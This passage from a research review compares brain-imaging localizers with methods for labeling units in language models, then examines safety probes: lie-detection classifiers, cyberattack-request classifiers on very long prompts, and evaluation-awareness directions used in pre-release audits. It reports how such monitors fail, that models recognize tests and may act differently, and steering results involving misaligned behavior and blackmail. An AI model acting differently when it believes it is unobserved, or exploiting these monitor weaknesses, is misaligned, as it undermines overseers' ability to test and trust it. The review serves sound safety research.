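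Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, tested whether a region's preference depends on the task. Fifty-two people read sentences and nonwords under up to five of six sets of instructions. Under some, they only had to press a button, while under others they had to remember words, answer a question about the sentence or judge whether its content was positive. The language network responded more to sentences than to nonwords under all six sets.

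The researchers also compared the voxels that each version marked, using the same overlap formula as Duncan and colleagues. Each map contained the top 10% of voxels in its search area, so two random maps would overlap by about 0.10. Within one person, maps from two runs of the same version overlapped by 0.59 on average, and maps from different versions by 0.50. Maps from two people doing the same version overlapped by only 0.13. In this case, the defenders of localizers were right that regions need to be found separately in each person.

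The active tasks also engaged a separate network that responds to many kinds of mental effort. A localizer that paired sentences with a demanding task and nonwords with an easy one could therefore mark effort-related regions as language regions.

The previous study varied the task but still showed sentences one word at a time. Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, used stories, dialogue and films. In 43 people, they localized the language network and the network for theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people think and want. They then measured how closely each person's activity in these networks followed the average of everyone else's. A high correlation means that something in the story or film affected the region similarly in different people.

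| What people heard or watched | Language network | Theory-of-mind network |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Audio play | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Dialogue | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Factual text, with little about thoughts or wishes | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Three silent films, average | about 0.21 | 0.31 |

(The language network's value for silent films is calculated from the differences that Paunov and colleagues report.)

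As their labels predict, the theory-of-mind network tracked silent films more closely than the language network did, while the language network tracked the factual text more closely. This is much better evidence that the networks kept their function than agreement on location is, because the researchers chose the material by its content and the results could have contradicted either label.

The evidence that the language network responds only to language is weaker. The network followed silent films about as closely as it followed the factual text. People may have been describing the films to themselves, or the correlation may partly reflect attention, which rises at the same exciting moments for everyone. Attention is a plausible explanation because even early auditory cortex followed the silent films, with a correlation of about 0.18. Either way, a correlation of 0.2 in the language network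 does not show that a person is processing language. The comparison also depends on a single factual text, which was probably less engaging than the stories.

### Stimulation and damage

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in patients' brains before an operation, and researchers can use these to disturb a small area and see what changes for the patient. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites in the FFA. When the researchers stimulated one site, his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper both looked distorted to him. With his eyes closed, he reported seeing a face. Stimulating the other two sites, only about a centimeter away, caused no distortion.

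This is good evidence that activity at one site affects the perception of faces. Stimulating two other sites had no noticeable effect even though they responded selectively, but stronger stimulation or a more sensitive test might have revealed one.

*Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) reports on another single patient, in whom stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant face regions less selective, including some in the opposite hemisphere. Stimulation could therefore distort how a patient sees a face by changing activity far from the electrode.

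The FFA may well be necessary for normal face recognition, but other regions are necessary too. Kanwisher and Yovel's patients could no longer recognize faces, but *The Orbitofrontal–Anterior Temporal Network Complements the Attention Network* (2026) notes that damage to the right anterior temporal cortex, farther forward in the brain than the FFA, can also cause face blindness. Steeby and colleagues cite evidence that disrupting another face-selective region, the occipital face area, impairs judgments of gender and emotion.

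### Tests that a label could fail

The face and language labels are credible because they passed tests that could have contradicted them. Nobody had chosen the 3.5 million images to suit the face area, and the AlexNet units failed on the same images. The silent films and the factual text could likewise have contradicted the language label. The film localizers provided little such support because they relied on responses in regions that already had labels.

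Natural stimuli were most useful for finding functions that nobody had thought to test, such as responses to food. They were less useful for identifying which feature a region responds to, because features occur together in them, such as faces with speech or food with color. Jain and colleagues addressed this by using natural photographs to form a hypothesis and a controlled localizer to test it. Researchers who label attention heads usually start with a controlled test instead and turn to natural text later, if at all.

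## What happened when localizers were applied to language models?

Researchers can give a language model the same stimuli they give a person in a scanner, so they can apply some brain localizers to models almost unchanged. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard language localizer to models and then removed the units it selected, after which the models largely lost their command of language. Later studies applied the method to theory of mind, mathematics and grammar, with weaker and less consistent results.

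### A language network in a model

The researchers ran 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words through each model, and recorded how active each unit was after every layer. The sentences and strings came from the localizer used to find the human language network. A unit in this study is a single number in the residual stream, not a part that computes something, such as an attention head. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total.

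AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) ÷ √(variance on sentences / 240 + variance on non-words / 240)

They called the highest-ranked units the model's language network. They zeroed these units in ten models and tested them on two grammar benchmarks and on GLUE, a set of broader language tests. For comparison, they zeroed equally many random units. The average scores across the ten models were:

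| Share of units zeroed | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

(These averages are calculated from the scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for each model.)

The effect varied a lot between models. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than 2. After the top 1% were removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

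The language units also responded to new stimuli much as the human language network does, most strongly to real sentences. They were more active for natural language than for arithmetic or computer code, which is some evidence for exclusivity.

The ablation alone doesn't show that the units are specific to language. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. It would fail in the same way if the units were needed for processing text of any kind.

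Studies like this one often conflate three questions: whether the localizer selects the same units again on similar stimuli, whether the model depends on those units, and whether it depends on them for the named function when it processes natural text.

### Picking the same units twice

The best evidence of repeatability concerns grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the two. When they did this separately on two halves of the pairs, the selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. By the same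 measure, overlap in Duncan and colleagues' short brain scans reached about 60% at best.

Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and its noun, also shared 15–23% of their units, compared with 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena. This difference is the basis for calling some of them agreement units. However, a program generated all the sentences, so both halves of a set contained the same sentence patterns. The overlap shows that the selection is repeatable on very similar stimuli.

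Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested stability for social reasoning in 20 models. The theory-of-mind localizer from brain imaging has only ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or signs, so the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition of four localizers. They selected units with 90% of the stimuli and checked whether those units also distinguished the two conditions in the other 10%. They repeated this for ten different splits:

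| Localizer | Splits in which the difference held up |
|---|---|
| Moral intent, beliefs in economic games, all stimuli combined | At least 9 of 10 |
| False beliefs, communicative intent | At least 8 of 10 |
| Stricter versions, in which a unit must separate every type of target story from every type of control | 5 to 7 of 10 |

Consistently selected units were not reliably more important to the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a phenomenon and how much damage removing them did. In the social-reasoning study, the moral-intent localizer was among the most stable, but removing the units it selected did not do credibly more damage than removing the least active units in the model.

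### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offered another explanation for the collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw. The experiment may have removed outlier units rather than a language network. Language models contain a few of these units, whose values can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for differences in activation will tend to pick outliers because they are large, and that zeroing them would damage every task.

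Random ablation is a poor control for this possibility because outliers are rare. Suppose a model has six outlier units that everything depends on. A random 1% of units will miss all six about 94% of the time (0.99⁶), so random ablation will usually look harmless whether or not the localized units are involved in language.

But size alone can't explain why the localizer would pick outliers, because the t-test corrects for it. A unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a variance of 0.5 on each, has a t-value of 0.3/√(0.5/240 + 0.5/240), or about 4.6. If every value is 20 times larger, the difference becomes 6 and the variances become 200, so t is still about 4.6. An outlier ranks high only if its value differs reliably between sentences and non-words. Some outliers may well meet that condition, and zeroing them would cause the general damage that Hanna and colleagues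 describe.

Zeroing a random 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units lowered performance by less than 1 point on average, but zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 9. Perhaps one of the three random draws included a few units that the whole model relies on.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly answer the objection. They took only grammatical sentences, labeled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer on two separate sets of these false pairs. If the localizer picked outliers whatever the stimuli, the two selections would overlap heavily, but they shared only 1% of their units. This makes it unlikely that the grammar localizer always returns the same large units, though the real selections could still include outliers.

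They also repeated their ablations, replacing units' values with an average instead of zero. Ablating the localized units then lowered performance by 7.9 points and ablating random ones lowered it by 5.8, a much smaller gap than with zeros (7.6 and 1.7). This check does little to resolve the objection, because the researchers describe averaging over all units in all layers rather than separately for each unit. In most of the models that average was very close to zero, so an outlier with a typical value of 50 would still have been set to about 0.

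### Theory of mind and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. For theory of mind, they used the false-belief and false-photograph stories. For the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of mental effort, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then zeroed the top 1% of units in ten models.

Removing theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen units, as expected, but only in some models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 81% of false-belief questions correctly when intact, 64.5% without its theory-of-mind units and 77% without randomly chosen units. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% without the theory-of-mind units, but to 47% without randomly chosen ones. The mathematics results were similarly mixed.

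Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units that each localizer ranked highest and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units or the units least active during the localizer task. On all six benchmarks, three for theory of mind and three for mathematics, zeroing the localized units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing the control units.

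On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, removing the least active units hurt performance significantly more than removing the localized or random ones. This is surprising, since zeroing a unit that is barely active should change little. One possible explanation is that these units were barely active during the localizer, which consisted of addition and subtraction, but more active on MATH, which also includes algebra and geometry.

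Jamaa and colleagues also found that removing the units selected by the mathematics localizer hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer. If the labels were right, removing the theory-of-mind units should have hurt more. The theory-of-mind localizer used only 20 stories, so its ranking of units may have been too noisy to identify the right ones.

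Localizers with more stimuli worked slightly better. Averaged over all their models and localizers, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that removing localized units hurt theory-of-mind performance slightly more than removing the least active units did. This difference came mainly from three of their eight localizers. Removing the units that some of these three identified also hurt the models' ability to keep track of objects in a story, by a similar amount. These units may support a general ability to track where things are, which stories about false beliefs also require.

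In one comparison, even the language localizer did no better than randomly chosen units. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Disturbing random units reproduced patients' overall errors in naming pictures just as well as disturbing localized units did. The comparison covered the patients only as a group, so it could have missed differences in how well each method matched individual patients.

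### How many units to remove

The advantage of localized units over random ones also depends on how many the researchers remove. Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the units they had found for each grammatical phenomenon and tested the model on new pairs of the same kind. These are the average losses in accuracy over all 67 phenomena, including agreement:

| Share of units zeroed | Loss without localized units | Loss without random units | Gap |
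|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points | 2.45 |

Removing the localized 0.5% of units does more than five times as much damage as removing a random 0.5%, but at 5% the localized units do only 1.2 times as much. Zeroing a random 5% of the residual stream evidently harms the model so much that the choice of units matters little.

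The smaller gap suggests that units ranked between 1% and 5% are not very specialized, since adding them raised the accuracy loss by 7.6 points, while adding the same number of random units raised it by 11. The gap doesn't undermine the result for the top 0.5%. The comparison is rough because a model that guesses still gets half of the pairs right, so one that starts at 80% can lose only 30 points. Someone who claims to have found a model's grammar units needs to say how many there are, because the evidence is good only for a small set.

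The loss also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. At 1%, it was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. The first two models account for almost two-thirds of the total. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether the units shared by several kinds of agreement are especially important, and they say this needs further work.

### Ranking units by their effect

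A localizer ranks units by how much their activity differs between conditions, but an active unit may have little influence on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect instead. They wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and calculated for each neuron:

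estimated effect = change in activation between the two problems × effect of a small change in activation on the model's preference for the right answer

If a neuron's activation changes by 2 and each unit of change shifts the preference by 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. A neuron whose activation changes a lot but has no influence on the answer gets an estimate of zero.

The study covered 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Removing language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on non-language tasks. Zero and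 mean ablation gave similar results.

This is much stronger evidence of specialization than a comparison with random units. If the selected neurons were outliers that every task needs, removing them would have hurt the other domains too. The result also suggests that the earlier failures with mathematics and theory of mind were at least partly due to the localizers, rather than a lack of specialized components. However, the study used mostly larger models, and neurons instead of slots in the residual stream, so the ranking method may not be the only reason for the difference.

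Hanna and colleagues also chose components by their effect, but their conclusion was more mixed. They extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For pairs of tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, the circuits had a median edge overlap of 0.15. This was hardly more than the 0.11 for pairs that combined one of these tasks with a task such as recalling a capital city. But a circuit for one task about form worked better on other such tasks than on tasks that required reasoning or knowledge. As with reworded tasks, this transfer is better evidence than the low overlap, and it fits the pattern Han and colleagues found.

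Methods that estimate a component's effect can still disagree with methods that measure its activity. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked this in an August audit of 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, zeroed them, and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in each language. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the loss depends on a neuron, and then by the difference in activation between the languages:

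| Ranking method | Models in which removing "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese significantly more | Models in which removing "English" neurons hurt English significantly more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Difference in activation | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Under the first ranking, models appear to have a separate set of neurons for Chinese but not for English, but this contrast disappears under the second. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that only the weakest claim holds, that most models have some components specific to a language. The ranking determines which language has these components and how cleanly they separate.

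The audit found a similar problem with neurons that respond to numbers: their labels depended on how the researchers searched for them. When the researchers looked for activity that changes linearly with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls. When they also allowed curves, they found that every model had neurons whose activity peaks at a middle value.

### Evidence from natural text

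Most of these ablations used tasks built for testing. Han and colleagues used pairs of matched problems, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used generated sentences. One of the theory-of-mind benchmarks consists of stories a program assembled from a list of people, objects and containers. The results are therefore evidence that the ablated components are necessary for those tasks, but they provide little evidence about ordinary documents.

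A few results come closer to natural text:

- GLUE includes real sentences, such as lines from film reviews. Without its top 1% of language units, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 69 to 46 on GLUE, compared with 67 without random units. This shows that the model needs the units for real sentences, but not that their function is specific to language.
- The MATH problems were written for people, not for a localizer. Removing the mathematics units did no special damage there.
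- Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their localizer on 40 pairs of more natural sentences. The selected units overlapped with the original agreement units more than chance would predict, but the researchers did not remove them and test the model on those sentences.
- The language audit measured prediction of whole sentences, which is close to what models do in ordinary use. It used only 44 sentences in each language, and its labels distinguish Chinese from English rather than one mental function from another.

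None of these studies tested whether the model depends on localized units specifically for their named function in ordinary documents. A test of agreement units could remove them while the model processes web pages, then compare how much performance drops at verbs that must agree with a subject and at other words. The units that localizers have found in language models have had no test comparable to those of the agreement circuit in pythia-1b, which has at least passed a test on edited Wikipedia sentences, or the human language network, which has been tested with stories and silent films.

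## How have labels used for safety fared on realistic data?

Accurate labels matter more in AI safety than in the study of grammar units, where a mistake does little harm. In safety work, developers use directions in activation space to detect lies, catch harmful requests and judge whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They usually find these directions with constructed examples, then rely on them in conversations with real users or in pre-release audits.

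The usual tool is an activation classifier, which researchers train on a model's internal activations (most papers call it a linear probe). The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The weights form a direction, which takes its label, such as "deception", from the training examples. The classifier misses cases if presence fails and raises false alarms if exclusivity fails.

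### Classifiers trained on instructed lies

Researchers can't easily collect lies that a model tells without being told to, so they mostly train classifiers on lies they asked for. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one deception classifier to tell whether a scientific statement followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest, using the same statements in both cases. They trained another on short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

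In the first of these datasets, only the instruction differs, so the classifier might respond to the instruction rather than to lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) checked for this problem in eight published classifiers, three of them from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a false answer from the model in character and a true answer from the same model as an ordinary assistant, 8,916 answers in total.

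Each classifier's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the classifier always rates the false answer as more truthful.

Most of the classifiers did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer then came after a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", so a classifier could succeed just by recognizing those prompts. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, including an adapted version of an older classifier and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built:

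| What the training examples contrast | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play characters who deceive or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after a lie or a true answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
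| True and false statements in a chat (adapted) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Nearly all the earlier classifiers rated the wrong answers as more truthful. The one exception scored 0.96 here but ranked answers backward on some of the other tests. Many directions labeled "truth" or "deception" apparently also track whether an answer follows instructions.

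If an operator orders a model to mislead its users, a classifier with this flaw could rate the model's lies as honest because they follow instructions.

The new classifier avoids the problem because its training examples include orders to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to produce it. Its scores with the characters are more informative, and were at least 0.90 in all three models. However, passing every known check does not guarantee that a classifier will pass others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" classifier scored almost perfectly on this test and on two others like it, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other difference between the examples must have caused the low score.

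AUROC also doesn't show how well a classifier would work as an alarm, and the study's main results don't include false-alarm rates. As a rough estimate, if the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of true answers would catch only about 30% of false ones at an AUROC of 0.90, and about 72% at 0.98.

### Which answers are lies

To test a lie detector on realistic deceit, researchers need to know which answers are lies. This is harder than checking which are false, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Researchers have good grounds for labeling an answer a lie if they told the model to lie, but such examples are artificial. When a model misleads someone without being told to, researchers have to work out whether it knew better, made a mistake or was playing a role.

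Von Klinski and colleagues counted any answer that contradicted the ordinary assistant's usual view as a lie. To establish that view, they sampled the assistant's answer to each question five times, and they dropped questions that it got wrong. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request therefore counts as lying, even though it deceives nobody. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user sees the same false statement whatever the model's reason for producing it. But a classifier that passes this test detects statements that contradict what the model normally says, which is a broader category than deception.

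Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, infers models' beliefs in other ways. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several of its datasets. In one, researchers trained models to know a user's gender and keep it secret. If a model denies knowing the gender, the denial counts as a lie when a parallel test shows that the model knows it. In another, a model gives a multiple-choice answer that contradicts its earlier one when the setting is harmful, such as helping to create a bioweapon.

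These labels are sensible, but they assume that a model believes the same thing in both settings. Von Klinski and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal representations of truth can change substantially during a conversation. They also report that the Goldowsky-Dill classifiers can fail on Liars' Bench. Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain some of those errors, but classifiers also fail on the square-bracket questions, where the right answer is clear.

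### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Labels for harmful requests are easier to check because the evidence is in the text. A security expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. This is probably one reason developers have tested classifiers for harmful requests more thoroughly and put them into use.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's classifiers for detecting when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the classifiers only on short prompts and conversations, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the classifiers on very long prompts, made by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

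A classifier gives each token a score and has to combine these into one verdict. The results depended heavily on how it did so:

| How the classifier combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
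| Sum of the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails because harmless text dilutes the attack. Suppose each token in a 900-token attack scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. In a 900,000-token prompt containing the attack, the average is (900 × 5 − 899,100) / 900,000, or about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 average for a prompt with no attack.

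Taking the highest score fixes this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million triggers the alarm and errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will trigger it about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

The first and third rows are especially useful for judging the label. Researchers train both classifiers as plain averages, but the one in the third row switches to the highest running average when in use. This change cut missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the direction must still have responded to attacks in long prompts. Presence therefore held, though the plain average had hidden it. Exclusivity was good enough for a short prompt, but not for one with almost a million chances for the direction to respond to something other than an attack.

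Kramár and colleagues chose the classifier in the last row for further experiments. It flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests, but missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security that the researchers had written to resemble such attacks. No method caught every deliberately disguised attack. Overall error fell when the 8% of prompts with the least certain classifications were passed to a language model, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

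Even low false-alarm rates can be a problem in a product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's defense against misuse refused 0.38% of real traffic, and that this rate and the extra computation limited how widely the company could use it. This suggests that a classifier that flags 1.2% of harmless long prompts needs a second check before it blocks anyone. The 0.38% figure isn't directly comparable to Google's results, because Anthropic's earlier system covered different risks and some of its refusals were presumably correct.

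### Directions for recognizing a test

Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the model's activations that shows whether it takes its input to be an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to find this direction. In each pair, one prompt had an opening such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other had one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They computed the direction as the average difference in activations between the two sets of prompts.

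In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, a direction labeled as representing evaluation separated real user prompts from prompts in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Random directions did not separate them as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that the direction represents evaluation, because benchmark prompts also differ from user prompts in format, length and topic.

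Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe's direction depends on the wording of the prompt's opening. He wrote six openings that suggest an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical tasks after each opening. For a given pair, the direction hardly depended on the tasks. Directions from two different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Changing the openings instead lowered the similarity to 0.37.

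Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models recognize tests better, and Noël could produce either answer. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the direction's score was 0.94 with one pair of openings and −0.82 with another. The pairs differed only in the opening that suggested ordinary use. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores, so a score from a single pair of openings provides almost no information about which model recognizes tests better.

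Noël also examined the dataset that these studies used to check their directions. Its 400 items are multiple-choice questions about testing and real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words, without access to any model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words like "choice" to identify the questions. Noël then built directions with randomly flipped labels, which removed any information about evaluation they might have captured. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the scoring method picks the best layer and ignores whether the direction points forward or backward.

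These results show that a high score on this dataset is weak evidence for the label but, as Noël says, they don't show that models fail to recognize tests. The problem also affects a newer paper, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which used the same dataset to check whether its directions isolate evaluation awareness.

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the direction predicts what a model says. They asked a judge model to rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed that the model knew it was in a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses got a 0. The correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and this rating never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. The direction therefore poorly predicts which prompts will lead a model to mention a test.

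### Steering in pre-release audits

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it. Heidari and colleagues found that steering toward "evaluation" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. This shows that the direction can influence what a model says, but not that the model normally uses it to recognize tests. Adding a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" could have much the same effect as writing those words in the prompt.

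*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested steering on a model built for research. The model's output contained a marker on 98.2% of benchmark questions but only 4.4% of real user prompts. Steering with one direction toward "deployment" cut the benchmark rate to 76.0%, and steering toward "evaluation" raised the rate on user prompts to 23.6%. Benchmark accuracy fell by less than three points in both cases. The direction had some effect, but the model still treated most inputs as it had before. The researchers picked the strongest of 33 combinations of layers and steering strength, so these figures probably overstate the effect somewhat.

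Anthropic used steering to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on evaluation awareness, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes the findings. The model recognized evaluations more often as training went on, and learned features related to evaluation also became active more often. The auditors then steered the model with these features to see how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of research strategy in interpretability, reports misaligned behavior at a rate of 0% without steering and 8% after the auditors subtracted the evaluation direction.

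The figures of 0% and 8% have two possible explanations. The more natural one is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognized the test. The other is that steering's disruptive side effects alone caused the bad behavior. Distinguishing between them requires steering just as strongly with directions unrelated to evaluation.

Such controls can also have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open model. gentic.news reports that unrelated directions, including one about where to put things on shelves, changed the model's blackmail rate as much as the evaluation directions did. A change in blackmail after steering was therefore not evidence, in that experiment, that the model had been responding to signs of a test. As with randomly chosen heads, one control is not enough, so auditors should check whether the evaluation direction's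 effect falls outside the range for many unrelated directions.

Auditors now use other labeled directions that raise similar questions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) examines the "emotion vectors" in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. A direction labeled "desperate" might track something like an emotion, or the kind of situation in which a person would feel desperate. Peiris notes that comparing the emotion vectors with the learned features could help settle the question, but that the card doesn't report both for the episodes that matter most for alignment.

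### When the model recognizes the probe task

Evaluation awareness could also make the other labels in this section unreliable. A language model may recognize some inputs as artificial and not others, and may behave differently when it does. The artificiality of a probe task can therefore change what a component does. This is less of a problem in brain scanning, where people know they are in an experiment whether they are looking at faces or objects, so the effect of knowing mostly cancels out when the two are compared.

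This could make a deception label wrong in two ways. If the deceptive training examples look more like tests than the honest ones do, the classifier may learn to detect tests. It would then miss lies in ordinary use and raise false alarms when an honest conversation resembled a test. If all the examples look like tests, the model may treat the lies as a harmless exercise. A lie told to a real user for the model's own ends might involve different components, which the training examples would never have activated.

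Several reports show that models recognize tests often enough for the problem to be taken seriously. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model often said it was in a test. In the system card passage that Willison quotes, the company says it expects the model also recognized tests without saying so. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

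Models can also recognize a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. One model describes an activation vector in words, a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

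This evidence shows that models recognize tests and suggests that they sometimes act differently as a result, but it doesn't yet show how much recognition changes the activity of a labeled component. To measure that, researchers could run a deception classifier on honest and deceptive answers, half of them in settings that look like tests and half in settings that look like real use. If the classifier separated honest from deceptive answers equally well in both halves, test recognition would be less of a worry. The second half would be hard to create, because a capable model may recognize a researcher's imitation of real use.

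### Monitors in use

Companies already use activation classifiers on the models they run. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the classifiers that Google now uses on Gemini. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Google's classifiers monitor only users' inputs, for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's also monitor the model's replies and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both systems detect misuse by people, and neither addresses deception by the model.

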